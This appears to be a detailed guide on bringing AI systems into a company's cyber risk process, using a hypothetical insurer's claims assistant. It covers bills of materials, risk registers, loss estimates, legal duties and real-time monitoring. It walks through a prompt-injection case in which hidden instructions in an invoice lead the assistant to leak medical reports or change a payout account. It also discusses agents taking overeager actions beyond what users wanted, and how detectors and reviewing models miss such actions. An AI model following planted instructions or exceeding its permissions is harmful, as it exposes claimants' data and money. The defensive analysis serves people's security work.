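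A company that has lock files must still decide which components to list. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three tools on more than 3,000 projects, with a fresh lock file for each. On JavaScript projects, one tool listed 98.7% of the components in the lock files, another 43.8% and the third 32.7%. The last two scored low mainly because they left out libraries that developers use only to build or test a program. Leaving these out is defensible for a list of what runs in production, but attackers have also targeted development libraries. An insurer that wanted to know what was on its developers' laptops would need a list that included them.

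When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, two of the tools produced empty lists. This is dangerous because a search of an empty list finds no vulnerable components, so the system looks safe. The insurer should treat an empty list as a failed scan.

None of the three tools ever filled in the supplier's name, although it was one of the minimum fields in the 2021 baseline. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) also reports that every tool it covers scored below 20% accuracy on suppliers and licences.

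The fields specific to AI are even emptier. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used OWASP's free generator to make bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The average bill of materials scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. These scores overstate completeness, since 20 of the points are for basic items, such as the name of the file format, that the generator always fills in.

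| Information | Share of lists that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Nearly every list had some text in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder. A company that checked only for blank fields would have passed almost all of them.

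Some of the gaps probably arose because the generator failed to collect information, rather than because the people who publish models left it out. Intended use, for example, was empty in all 97,940 lists. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's design may have affected which fields appear. They also measured only whether information was present, so some of the entries counted as complete may be wrong.

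Other attempts at automation have had mixed results. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large software company in which automatic collection filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models. Pepe and colleagues did better with their own tool, AIGen, which takes data directly from the software that engineers use to track training. They rated 59% of the 124 fields it produced as perfect and another 32% as good, but they tested it on only eight projects.

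AIGen copies facts such as training settings from existing records, and these were consistently correct. It uses a language model to write the descriptive fields, which sometimes contained fabricated information. The insurer could let software fill in versions and hashes, but a person who knows the system should check any text about its purpose or limitations. An invented limitation is arguably worse than a blank field, because readers are less likely to look for the real one.

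### Limits of the record

Even with a complete and accurate bill of materials, the insurer could not predict how its model will behave. An engineer can look up a version of claimpdf and learn that it has a known flaw, but cannot use a model's size and training method to work out how it will respond to a new email. The October test, in which the model ignored 46 of 50 hidden instructions, is the closest thing in the record to a prediction, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

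The record also depends on what suppliers are willing to disclose. If researchers found that someone had poisoned a popular training dataset, a company with good records could search for every model trained on it, which is one of the uses Morgan Lewis suggests for these lists. The insurer's search would find nothing, because its record lists the provenance of its model's training data as "unknown". The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to disclose some of this information to the companies that use them, but the insurer cannot count on getting it for every product.

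Hosted models cause a further problem because the supplier can change them without changing their names. If the insurer ran the model on its own computers, it could calculate the file's hash every day to check whether somebody had replaced it. It can't do this with a hosted model, because it only sends text to a service called "Example Large" and gets text back. The supplier could put a different model behind that name, and the insurer's record would stay the same.

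CISA sees a related problem with all cloud software, which can change so often that issuing a new list each time might overwhelm both the vendor and the customer. It suggests that customers could instead fetch a snapshot of the current list automatically. That would help the insurer only if the supplier offered such a service and included the model's version in the snapshot.

If the supplier sells dated versions of its model, the insurer should choose one and put the date in the record. The contract could also require the supplier to give notice before changing or retiring that version. Without the model file, the insurer would still have to trust the supplier about which version it was using, so it should repeat the October test regularly and compare the results.

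## How are AI systems brought into a company's cyber risk process?

The insurer knows from its records that the claims assistant's database account has more permissions than it needs. It still has to decide whether to fix the account before doing other work, how much the fix is worth, and who may accept the risk in the meantime. Companies make these decisions through their cyber risk process. The Cyber AI Profile, a draft NIST guide by Megas and colleagues, advises companies to bring AI into their existing process instead of building a separate one.

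### From request to approval

The claims assistant went live before going through the risk process, so the head of claims now has to ask for permission to keep it running. A new system would go through the same steps before launch.

The request starts with an intake form about the system's purpose, data, tools and supplier. The insurer sends the form to its legal, technical, purchasing and governance teams, because AI raises questions for all four. The security team also compares the answers with the inventory. The head of claims wrote that the assistant "adds notes to claims", which is its purpose, but the inventory entry shows it can also change the bank account for a payout.

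The team then classifies the system to decide how much scrutiny it needs.

| Class | Rule | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No confidential data and no tools | Chatbot for tidying up public text | Add it to the inventory |
| Medium | Confidential data, or tools whose results a person checks | Coding agent whose changes a developer approves | Standard security questions |
| High | Medical or bank details, or power to change records without a check | Claims assistant | Full threat analysis and a senior manager's approval |

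A system's risk class depends on what it can access and do. The same rented model could power both a low-risk chatbot and the high-risk claims assistant, so classifying systems by model name would be of little use.

For a high-class system, the team works out what could go wrong and describes each threat by its cause, route and result, because nobody can rate an entry that just reads "AI risk". One threat is a leak that starts when a policyholder sends in an invoice containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them, searches for other claimants' medical reports and copies these into a note on the policyholder's own claim. The policyholder then gets the reports by asking for a copy of the claim file. Someone who stole the assistant's database key could take claimants' details more directly.

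Published catalogues can help the team think of threats it would otherwise miss. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. Megas and colleagues also recommend ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the non-profit MITRE, and the AI Incident Database. They expect new prompt injection techniques to appear in AI research journals more often than in the usual security news sources, so someone on the team should follow both.

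The team rates the leak by estimating how often it might happen and how much it would cost. The insurer uses three bands for each. A risk is "rare" if it is expected less than once in ten years, "frequent" if expected more than once a year, and "occasional" in between. The cost is "minor" below $50,000, "severe" above $1 million, and "serious" in between.

The October test might seem to make a leak unlikely, because the model ignored 46 of 50 hidden instructions. But it followed the other four, or 8%, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 emails would work is:

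1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%

How often leaks happen therefore depends largely on how many people try to cause one. The team rates the leak as occasional and severe, which counts as a high risk on the insurer's scale.

A company can treat a risk by reducing it, avoiding it, passing some of the cost to someone else, or accepting it. The insurer could avoid the leak by disconnecting the assistant from the mailbox, but it would lose most of the assistant's value. Cyber insurance from another insurer would pay some of the bills but would not make the medical reports private again. The insurer chooses to reduce the risk. Its engineers need until 31 January 2027 to replace the database account with one that can only add notes to the claim in hand, and to limit the document search to that claim.

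Someone has to accept the full risk until the engineers finish, and whatever risk remains afterward. At the insurer, a department head can accept an expected loss of up to $250,000 a year, and anything larger goes to the chief risk officer. The security team advises but does not accept risks. If it did, department heads would get the benefits of their AI systems and have little reason to pay for making them safer.

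The team records the result in the risk register, the company's list of known risks and the decisions about them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider obtains claimants' medical and bank details through the claims assistant |
| Causes | Hidden instructions in an email, or a stolen key |
| Rating now | High (occasional, severe) |
| Treatment | Narrower database account and document search, by 31 January 2027 |
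| Expected rating afterwards | Medium (occasional, serious) |
| Accepted by | Chief risk officer until 31 January, then the head of claims |
| Next review | February 2027, or sooner if the model, permissions, supplier contract or owner changes |

An acceptance should expire. Without an end date, the engineers could miss their deadline and the temporary approval would quietly become permanent.

Reviews also matter more for AI than for most software. Megas and colleagues warn that sometimes the only way to learn the effects of changing a model is to make the change and test the result. So if the supplier releases a new version of the assistant's model, the insurer should repeat the October test before switching, even if the supplier calls the update minor.

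The largest risks then go to the people who run the whole company. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide from October, explains how to use technology risk registers as input to a company's overall risk profile. At the insurer, the board would see the leak beside risks such as a bad flood season. A leak rated "high" is hard to compare with a flood measured in dollars, which is one reason to estimate the leak's cost.

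### The six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework

The insurer can check its risk management steps for gaps by comparing them with the Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of what a security programme should achieve. NIST (2024) divides version 2.0 of the framework into six functions.

| Function | What the company does | For the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets its strategy, policies and responsibilities, and checks that they work | Decide who may accept a risk, and how large a risk |
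| Identify | Learns what it has and what could go wrong | Keep the inventory entry and analyse threats |
| Protect | Uses safeguards to prevent incidents or limit the damage | Narrow the database account |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Investigate a run of failed tool calls |
| Respond | Contains an incident and tells the people affected | Cancel the assistant's keys |
| Recover | Restores systems and data | Correct claims that the assistant altered |

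Most of the steps from intake to acceptance belong to Govern and Identify. The ability to switch off the assistant outside working hours is part of Respond, and the insurer could complete all of these steps without having it.

The functions contain 22 categories and 106 subcategories, and each subcategory is an outcome with a code. For example, ID.AM-02, the second outcome under the asset management category of Identify, is that the company maintains inventories of the software, services and systems it manages. NIST describes the outcomes as "not a checklist of actions to perform" and leaves each company to decide how to achieve them. The outcomes need not be achieved in the order listed, and a company should work on all six functions at once.

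The framework explicitly applies to AI systems, but its outcomes are so general that a company can easily overestimate its progress. The insurer might say it had achieved ID.AM-02 because it had a software list, even if that list omitted every coding agent. It should record the evidence for each outcome as well as the answer.

A company can use the framework to write two profiles of itself. The Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves and how well, and the Target Profile records the outcomes it wants. The company then lists the work needed to close the gaps between them. NIST and others also publish Community Profiles, which are starting points for companies that share an industry, technology or threat.

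### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, is a Community Profile for AI. It goes through the framework's outcomes and adds advice for three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting a company's own AI systems, such as the claims assistant. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts. "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI, for example to imitate a policyholder's voice on the phone.

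The December 2025 draft gives each outcome a priority for each focus area. A 1 is high, a 2 is moderate and a 3 is "foundational", which the draft distinguishes from low. The priorities show what to do sooner, not how difficult the work is.

The following four outcomes matter for the insurer's inventory and monitoring.

| Outcome | Priority under Secure | Reasoning in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Keep inventories of software, services and systems (ID.AM-02) | 2 | AI inside other products, especially bought ones, can be hard to spot |
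| Keep inventories of data (ID.AM-07) | 1 | Altered data may be a sign of poisoning, and outside training data adds uncertainty |
| Monitor hardware, software and data in use (DE.CM-09) | 1 | AI can create data and run its own code without a person |
| Correlate information from several sources (DE.AE-03) | 3 | Standard security practice applies |

Megas and colleagues suggest that some companies may address only the high-priority outcomes at first. If the insurer did this, it would start monitoring its AI systems before it finished listing them. It would then probably monitor the claims assistant, which everyone knows about, and miss an agent that a developer had built independently. The software inventory should have at least as high a priority as the monitoring that depends on it.

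The reasons for the data inventory apply more to a company that trains its own models than to one that rents them. The insurer should still give the outcome high priority, because it needs to know which files in the document store contain medical details and where each file came from.

The draft's fullest description of an AI inventory is in the Defend column, where the advice on ID.AM-02 is to list AI models, interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with their connections and permissions. This is also good advice for the claims assistant, which has nothing to do with cyber defence, but a reader who looked only at the Secure column would miss it.

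The low priority given to correlating sources is also questionable. The same outcome has priority 1 under Defend, because combining logs helps AI tools find unusual events. But a company also needs combined logs to protect its own AI. Without them, it could miss a leak that a coding agent causes through two actions that are each permitted.

Megas and colleagues call the draft's choice of priorities "a subjective exercise" based on experience in the field and expert opinion, and they expect companies to change the priorities. The ratings do not follow one clear rule. Monitoring outside suppliers has priority 1 under Secure, although the methods are the same as before. Correlating sources has priority 3, and the draft's only comment is that standard practice applies. Recording the likelihood and impact of threats has priority 1, but using that information to decide what to fix has priority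 3.

The priorities may also change in the next version. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and in April NIST (2026) held an online session on feedback about the document, including how to clarify its priorities and advice. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers topics including governance problems, the need for consistent terms, and how stable the guidance will be over time.

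NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Companies can use the December 2025 draft now, but should not base long-term plans on its individual ratings.

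### Control overlays and ISO/IEC 42001

The Cyber AI Profile helps the insurer decide which outcomes to work on, but an engineer needs more specific instructions. NIST has a separate catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which lists particular safeguards such as limiting each account to the access it needs. An overlay adapts a set of these controls to a particular situation.

NIST is writing overlays for several uses of AI. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, with examples such as forecasting machine failures and screening job applicants. It planned to release a draft of that overlay by the end of June, followed by volumes on generative AI, AI developers and finally agents, and aimed to finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026, however, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed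 no document newer than the January outline.

The insurer may therefore wait a long time for an overlay that fits the claims assistant, but it can fix the database account without one. The outline assumes that a company already has a risk process and NIST's "moderate" set of ordinary controls, which includes least privilege. Under this rule, an account should have only the access its job requires. The predictive AI overlay would extend the rule from people to models and data pipelines, but the assistant's account already violates it without that extension.

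ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI as a whole. A company that follows it must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls and explain any it leaves out. It must also assess how its AI systems affect people, audit its own work and correct problems. If the claims assistant consistently recommended lower payouts for older claimants, that would fall under ISO/IEC 42001 but not the Cyber AI Profile, which deals only with cybersecurity.

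An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. When the insurer buys software, a certificate shows that an auditor has checked how the vendor manages AI. But the vendor chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so the insurer should check that the customer-service product is included. The insurer should also ask for evidence that the product resists prompt injection, because the certificate covers a management process rather than the product itself.

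| Guidance | What it provides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | 106 outcomes for a whole security programme | Final since February 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Priorities and advice on AI for those outcomes | Draft under revision |
| Control overlays | Specific controls for different uses of AI | Outline of one overlay |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI, with certification | Final since December 2023 |

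A company does not need all four. The insurer could organise its security work around the Cybersecurity Framework, take ideas from the Cyber AI Profile, and seek ISO certification only if customers want it.

### Estimating the cost of a leak

The insurer could not work out the cost of its own risk from any of this guidance. Megas and colleagues think companies should calculate AI risk differently from other software risk because AI is less predictable, but they offer no formula. The simplest method is to multiply how often an incident is expected to happen by how much each one would cost.

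Suppose the security team expects the claims assistant to cause 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years. A leak would cost $2 million in investigators, lawyers, letters to claimants and compensation. The expected annual loss is:

0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000

This is an average over many years. If leaks happen independently at this rate, about 82% of years will have no leaks, and a year with one leak will cost about $2 million.

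The insurer is considering two treatments. Narrower permissions would not change the number of leaks but would reduce the cost of each to $0.5 million, because an attacker would reach far fewer records. A detector that flags suspicious events would stop 70% of leaks, reducing the expected number to 0.06 a year. If the two effects are independent, using both would reduce the expected loss to $30,000 a year.

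| Treatment | Leaks per year | Cost per leak | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Narrower permissions | 0.2 | $0.5 million | $100,000 |
| Detector | 0.06 | $2 million | $120,000 |
| Both | 0.06 | $0.5 million | $30,000 |

The detector saves $280,000 a year on its own, but only another $70,000 if the insurer narrows the permissions first. If it costs $100,000 a year, including the time staff spend checking its alerts, it is worth buying only if the permissions have not been narrowed. A vendor has an incentive to quote the larger saving.

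The effects may also depend on each other. A detector might work mainly by flagging when the assistant reads hundreds of files. With narrower permissions, the remaining leaks would involve only a few records each, so the detector might stop 30% of them instead of 70%. It would then save only $30,000, leaving an expected loss of $70,000 with both treatments.

### How much should a company trust the estimate?

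The estimate of 0.2 leaks a year is the least certain number, because the assistant is new and public databases contain few clear cases of prompt injection for comparison. A cautious team might say that the true frequency is between 0.05 and 0.8 leaks a year, or between one every 20 years and four every five years. The expected losses would then also have wide ranges.

| Treatment | At 0.05 leaks a year | At 0.8 leaks a year |
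|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $1.6 million |
| Narrower permissions | $25,000 | $400,000 |
| Detector | $30,000 | $480,000 |
| Both | $7,500 | $120,000 |

The column headings show frequencies before treatment. The highest untreated loss in the range is 16 times the lowest, even before allowing for any doubt about the $2 million.

Critics of such estimates argue that there is too little data to support them. The insurer's own experience will not help much for several years. The chance of a first year without a leak would be 95% if the true frequency were 0.05 leaks a year, and still 45% if it were 0.8, so one year without a leak would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Five years without a leak would be much stronger evidence, with chances of 78% and 2%, but by then the insurer would probably have changed the model, tools and permissions, and attackers would have changed their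 methods.

The average cost can also hide the outcome that matters most. Ten leaks would average $2 million if nine cost $200,000 each and one cost $18.2 million. The insurer might easily survive the nine but struggle with the tenth, yet the expected loss would be the same as for ten leaks of $2 million each.

The approval limits also create an incentive to underestimate frequency. The head of claims can accept an expected loss of up to $250,000 a year. At a frequency of 0.2, the untreated leak exceeds that limit and goes to the chief risk officer. An estimate of 0.1 would lower the expected loss to $200,000, so the head of claims could approve it alone, and nobody could prove the estimate wrong. The insurer can guard against this by using the top of the range to decide who must approve a risk.

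Supporters of numerical estimates reply that a company cannot avoid guessing. When the team rated the leak "occasional" and "severe", it was also guessing the leak's frequency and cost, but in wide bands that hid the details. Those bands can put risks in the wrong order. If staff paste claimants' details into public chatbots 20 times a year, and each case costs $40,000 to investigate and report, the insurer would rate this "frequent" and "minor", which might count as medium. But these cases would cost $800,000 a year, twice as much as the leak, which rates as high. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described this flaw in risk matrices, the grids that combine such bands.

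Supporters also recommend using ranges instead of single figures. In FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a common method, analysts estimate ranges for the frequency and cost of an incident, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from them. The resulting spread of possible losses can show, for example, a 5% chance of losing more than a certain amount in a year. This makes the risk of a rare, very expensive leak visible, but the accuracy of the result still depends on the ranges the analysts chose.

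Even a wide range of estimated savings can be enough to make a decision. Narrower permissions would save between $75,000 and $1.2 million a year, so if the engineers' work costs $20,000, the insurer should go ahead without settling the exact frequency of leaks. The detector is a harder choice. With the permissions already narrower, it would save between $17,500 and $280,000 a year, and it would cover its $100,000 cost only if there would otherwise be more than about 0.29 leaks a year. Before buying the detector, the insurer should look for better evidence of how often leaks happen or test the detector cheaply.

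The case for estimating is therefore strongest when the company uses the numbers to compare specific choices. If it just showed the board a figure of $400,000 with no range or explanation, much of the critics' concern would be justified.

### Legal duties

The law can require a safeguard even when an estimate suggests it is not worth the money. In the EU, the AI Act sets extra rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The rules on security and monitoring apply to both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the company that uses it.

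- **Logging:** The provider must build the system so that it records events automatically. The company using it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Cybersecurity:** The provider must protect the system against attacks suited to AI, such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail.
- **Monitoring:** The provider must keep collecting information about how the system performs after release. The company using it must monitor its operation, assign people to oversee it and report serious incidents.

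Many of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The claims assistant probably falls outside the high-risk category, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims handling. If the insurer later used the assistant to help set health insurance prices, it could become high-risk. The insurer could then have the duties of a provider as well as a user, because it built the assistant itself. The inventory entry should therefore record the system's purpose precisely, and a new purpose should trigger a review.

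Financial firms have other duties that already apply, whether or not a system counts as high-risk AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for most financial firms since January 2025, requires them to manage technology risks, keep an inventory of their technology, detect unusual activity and test their defences. They must report major incidents, giving first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of one. They must also keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, in which an insurer covered by this law would have to include its contract for the claims assistant's hosted model.

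In the US, the duties depend on the state and the type of firm. New York's financial regulator requires the insurers it licenses to assess their cyber risks at least once a year, keep an inventory of their information systems and report certain incidents within 72 hours. Companies listed on a US stock exchange generally have four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material (important to investors). An insurer can meet these deadlines only if it notices the incident and has already decided who will report it.

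## What can real-time monitoring see, and how well does it detect attacks?

The insurer has not yet decided whether to buy a detector. NIST's draft profile gives monitoring a high priority but leaves each company to choose what to record and which detectors to use. Recording comes first because a detector can work only on recorded events.

### The telemetry from one request

Suppose the repair invoice arrives at 9:14 a.m. with its hidden instruction for the assistant to change the payout's bank account. The assistant's software signs in to the mailbox and fetches the email. It searches the document store for the policy, then sends the prompt to the model. The model returns a request to use the database writer. The software runs the writer, which changes the account number.

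Each step can leave a record. The table compares the claims assistant, which the insurer built, with the customer-service product, which runs on its vendor's servers.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it: claims assistant | Who holds it: customer-service product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Account, time and network address | Insurer | Insurer, for its own staff and the product's token |
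| Retrieved documents | Search terms and the files found | Insurer | Vendor |
| Prompt | Instructions, email and retrieved text | Insurer and model supplier | Vendor and its model supplier |
| Model output | Text, or a request to use a tool | Insurer and model supplier | Vendor and its model supplier |
| Tool call | Tool, arguments, result and any error | Insurer | Vendor |
| Database change | Account, field, old and new values | Insurer | Insurer, if the product writes to its database |
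| Network traffic | Destination, time and amount of data | Insurer | Insurer, for staff connections only |

The insurer has its share of these records only if its engineers turned on logging. Even then, most of the records look ordinary. The database log shows an approved account making a permitted change, and the network log shows a connection to the usual model supplier. The hidden line appears only in the email and the prompt. To connect it to the changed bank account, an analyst has to link records from several systems. This is easy if the software gives every record from one request the same identifier, but slow if the analyst has to match records by time.

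The insurer might see in its own logs that the customer-service product's token opened 400 customer records in an hour, but not the question or hidden instruction that led to this. It can ask the vendor for the missing logs in its contract. Otherwise, it depends on the vendor to notice an attack.

Some suppliers run their own detectors inside the model service. Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* points out that customers may then be unable to tell whether a blocked user gave up or kept trying until something worked. These detectors also tend to cover only the model, not the tools or MCP servers around it. Netskope sells an alternative, but both gaps would matter to the insurer.

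The insurer has even less information about a chatbot opened with a personal account, since the proxy log may be its only record. A coding agent's commands are on the developer's laptop, and the model's output is at both ends of the connection.

A company can collect more of these records in one place with a gateway, a checkpoint that can log, filter or block each request sent through it to an AI model. The insurer could send traffic from the claims assistant and the approved coding agents through a gateway, but it would still need the database log to confirm what changed. The gateway would also hold keys and sensitive text, so it would need its own entry in the inventory.

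*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which only 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. Only 17% monitored the traffic between agents.

### A common log format

Suppliers and software libraries may use different names for the same facts, which makes their records hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, is writing a standard set of names for AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model calls and agents, with extra details for suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

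The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. For the claims assistant, the span for the database change might include these fields:

```
{
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "database_writer",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_5821",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
    "claim": "C-20417",
    "field": "payout_account"
  }
}
```

With the default settings, the insurer would not record the tool arguments. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lets companies choose whether to record prompts, outputs, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results, and all of these are off by default. The log would show that the assistant used the database writer at 9:14, but not that it changed a bank account.

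The default is sensible because prompts can be very long, and the assistant's prompts contain medical reports and bank details. If the insurer copied them into its ordinary logs, every engineer with access to the logs could read the medical reports. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the log. An analyst could then follow the sequence of events and ask for permission to open the email only if something looked wrong.

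The format has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered. If the supplier reports the exact version in its response, this would help the insurer notice a change in the model behind the name "Example Large".

The format also distinguishes tools that run on the agent's side from those that run on the customer's side. The insurer's own software runs the database writer, so its engineers can record every call. If a tool such as web search ran on the supplier's servers, the insurer would need the supplier to provide the record.

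The field names are not yet stable. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in five successive versions, one of which replaced the field for the supplier's name. After that upgrade, a detection rule that looked for the old field would match nothing and give no error message. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June and had not officially released them by 21 August. The insurer can still use the format, but it should retest its rules whenever it updates the logging software.

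### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a fixed rule. An engineer writes a condition, software checks every event against it, and a match triggers a response. For example, the claims assistant's job is to add notes, so a rule could flag any attempt to change another field. That rule would catch the altered bank account however the attacker worded the invoice.

Fixed rules are fast and easy to explain, but they cover only the problems their writers anticipated. *trajectory-judge* (2026) applied eight rules to records of agents' work that contained deliberate faults. The rules caught 67% of the faults with no false alarms. They missed every case in which an agent used the wrong tool without breaking any other rule, because none of the eight specified which tools the agent had to use. A ninth rule, written afterwards, caught all 50 of those cases, but it also flagged 27 of 47 ordinary runs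 that the first eight had passed.

### Classifiers that read text

A trained classifier looks for signs of an attack in the text itself. Its developers collect thousands of examples, label each one harmless or malicious, and train a small model to tell the two kinds apart. The model gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the company treats any text that scores above a threshold it has chosen as suspicious. At the insurer, the classifier would score each email and retrieved document before it entered the prompt.

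The consultancy Wavestone tested cloud suppliers' filters in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* and found that higher sensitivity caught more malicious prompts but also blocked more harmless ones.

Classifiers can mistake a message for an attack when a person would see that it is harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a user's password and receives the confirmation "Password updated." PIGuard, a popular free classifier, gave this message an attack score of 1.00, the highest possible.

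### Comparison with usual behaviour

A third approach looks for unusual actions and ignores what the text says. The company records how a system normally behaves and flags large departures from that baseline. The claims assistant usually reads an email, looks up one policy and writes one note, so a run in which it opened 300 medical reports would stand out.

*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector of this kind for agents. It uses the tool calls in a gateway's logs to work out which tools normally follow which. A language model then summarises the conditions that go with each sequence, such as a knee complaint leading to an orthopaedic referral. The detector flags a new run if the order of the tools is unfamiliar or the conditions don't fit that order.

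Its developers tested it on two simulated agents, one that directed patients to clinics and one that handled purchase requests. With the best of five language models, it caught 96% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs and 93% of the purchasing agent's. Judging from the published accuracy figures, it also flagged about 3% and 7% of their normal runs, respectively.

*From Noise to Signal* (2026) warns that baselines may lose sensitivity when odd behaviour continues for a long time, because the behaviour becomes part of what counts as normal. Legitimate changes can also cause false alarms. If the insurer gave the assistant a new tool, the tool's first week of use would look suspicious.

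Experts disagree somewhat about how much to rely on this approach. In interviews for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), one expert called it the best available way to detect threats nobody has seen before. The study also reports the view that its record in cybersecurity is mixed and that rules written by people have historically worked better. These views are compatible if a company uses rules for the attacks it can describe and baselines for the rest.

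Agents are difficult for detection products trained on malicious software. As Canale and Soulis put it, an agent does what its user asked, with the user's own permissions. Comparing activity with a baseline may show that a coding agent is unusually busy, but the company can tell whether anyone authorised it only by checking its own policy.

### A second model that reviews actions

A company can also have a second language model check what the first one is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this works in the company's coding agent:

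1. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For anything else, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then gives a quick yes or no on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
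4. If the model still decides to block the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route.

The reviewing model never receives the web pages and files that the agent reads, so instructions hidden in them cannot reach it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, because a persuasive one might influence its decision. A separate detector scans incoming text for prompt injections.

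The claims assistant often works with no user present, so the insurer would have to have the reviewing model compare actions with the purpose in the inventory entry instead of a user's request. A request to change a payout account does not fit "write notes for claims handlers", and the reviewing model could recognise this without reading the invoice.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

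| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

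A reviewing model's accuracy can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) asked one model to spot malicious prompts using four differently worded sets of instructions, and its accuracy varied. A company that changes the wording should therefore test the model again.

### Log, alert, hold or block

Once a detector has flagged an event, the company can respond in several ways.

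| Response | Delay | Privacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Almost none | The company keeps sensitive text, though people may never read it | Nobody acts until someone looks |
| Alert | Almost none for the AI system | An analyst may read a claimant's email or medical report | The harm may already have happened |
| Hold for approval | Minutes or hours | A reviewer may read the material behind every held action | Reviewers get tired and approve too much |
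| Block | Milliseconds or seconds for every event checked | Software reads everything, but people need not | A false alarm stops legitimate work |

A detector can hold or block an action only if it finishes before the action takes place. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports a typical delay of 2 milliseconds for its fixed rules and about 1.6 seconds when it also used a language model. In *NEXUS* (2026), a small purpose-built monitor took 0.2 milliseconds, while a language model took about 1.2 seconds but was more accurate. A claimant would not notice an extra 1.6 seconds, but a developer whose coding agent made 300 checked calls in an afternoon would wait an extra eight minutes.

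Adding a slower check by a language model can be worth the delay. In the *AgentTrust* developers' own test, it cut missed attacks from 6.4% to 0.3%, but raised the share of harmless actions flagged from 2.1% to 4.8%.

People are often poor at reviewing actions held for their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each was asked to approve one clearly dangerous command among other requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

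Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was about to make automatic review the default. The testers had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than a claims handler would be with real payments. The decline within the study is stronger evidence, as testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The insurer should therefore hold only rare and serious actions for human review. A person may properly read three bank account changes a day, but is unlikely to do the same with 300 notes.

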